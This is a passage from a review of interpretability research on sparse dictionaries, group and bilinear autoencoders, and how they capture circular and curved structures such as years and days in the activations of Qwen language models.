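where the sum covers the active blocks, D_g contains the directions in block g, z_g gives the position within the block, and ε is the error. A block with two directions at right angles can hold an entire circle, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The length of z_g is the same at every point, so the block is equally active for all seven days, and there is no reason to split them.

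In theory, this should reduce tiling if each block has enough directions. A curve that spans six dimensions doesn't fit into a block of two, so the method might still divide it among several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) extends the approach by using the objects in an image to guide which groups the dictionary learns. These results don't show whether blocks would keep years or places together in a language model.

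*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies a version of the bilinear autoencoder to language models. Each unit multiplies two linear projections of the activation x, (l·x)(r·x), and the network learns to rebuild the products of all pairs of coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. A sum of units is also a quadratic function, so researchers can work out its shape from the weights without running any text through the model.

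Dooms and Gauderis trained one on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and looked for groups of units that interacted strongly. They inspected about 50 groups, and roughly half had curved or otherwise nonlinear structure. One group arranged the first digits of years in a circle. Because Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, the circle may reflect the digits rather than time.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, built the combinations into the dictionary. A single composite unit can now compute

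z = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are at right angles in the plane of a circle, z is the squared radius, which is the same everywhere on the circle. One unit therefore detects the whole circle, and the projections onto w₁ and w₂ give the position on it.

In the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, the composite units rebuilt the activations better than units with one direction each, partly because they are more flexible. Units with no limit on the number of directions did better still, but most composite units needed no more than about five dimensions. The choice of units again depended on the training settings. When the researchers varied only the sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% for similar levels of sparsity. Replacing directions with quadratic functions therefore doesn't produce a unique list of concepts.

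One composite unit in Qwen 3.5 responds selectively to years. In a three-dimensional view of its directions, the years lie along several straight lines, even though the unit could have covered a continuous curve without splitting it. Dooms and colleagues chose this example by hand, and the lines could correspond to digits or to different contexts. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing an activation within this subspace changes the year the model outputs.
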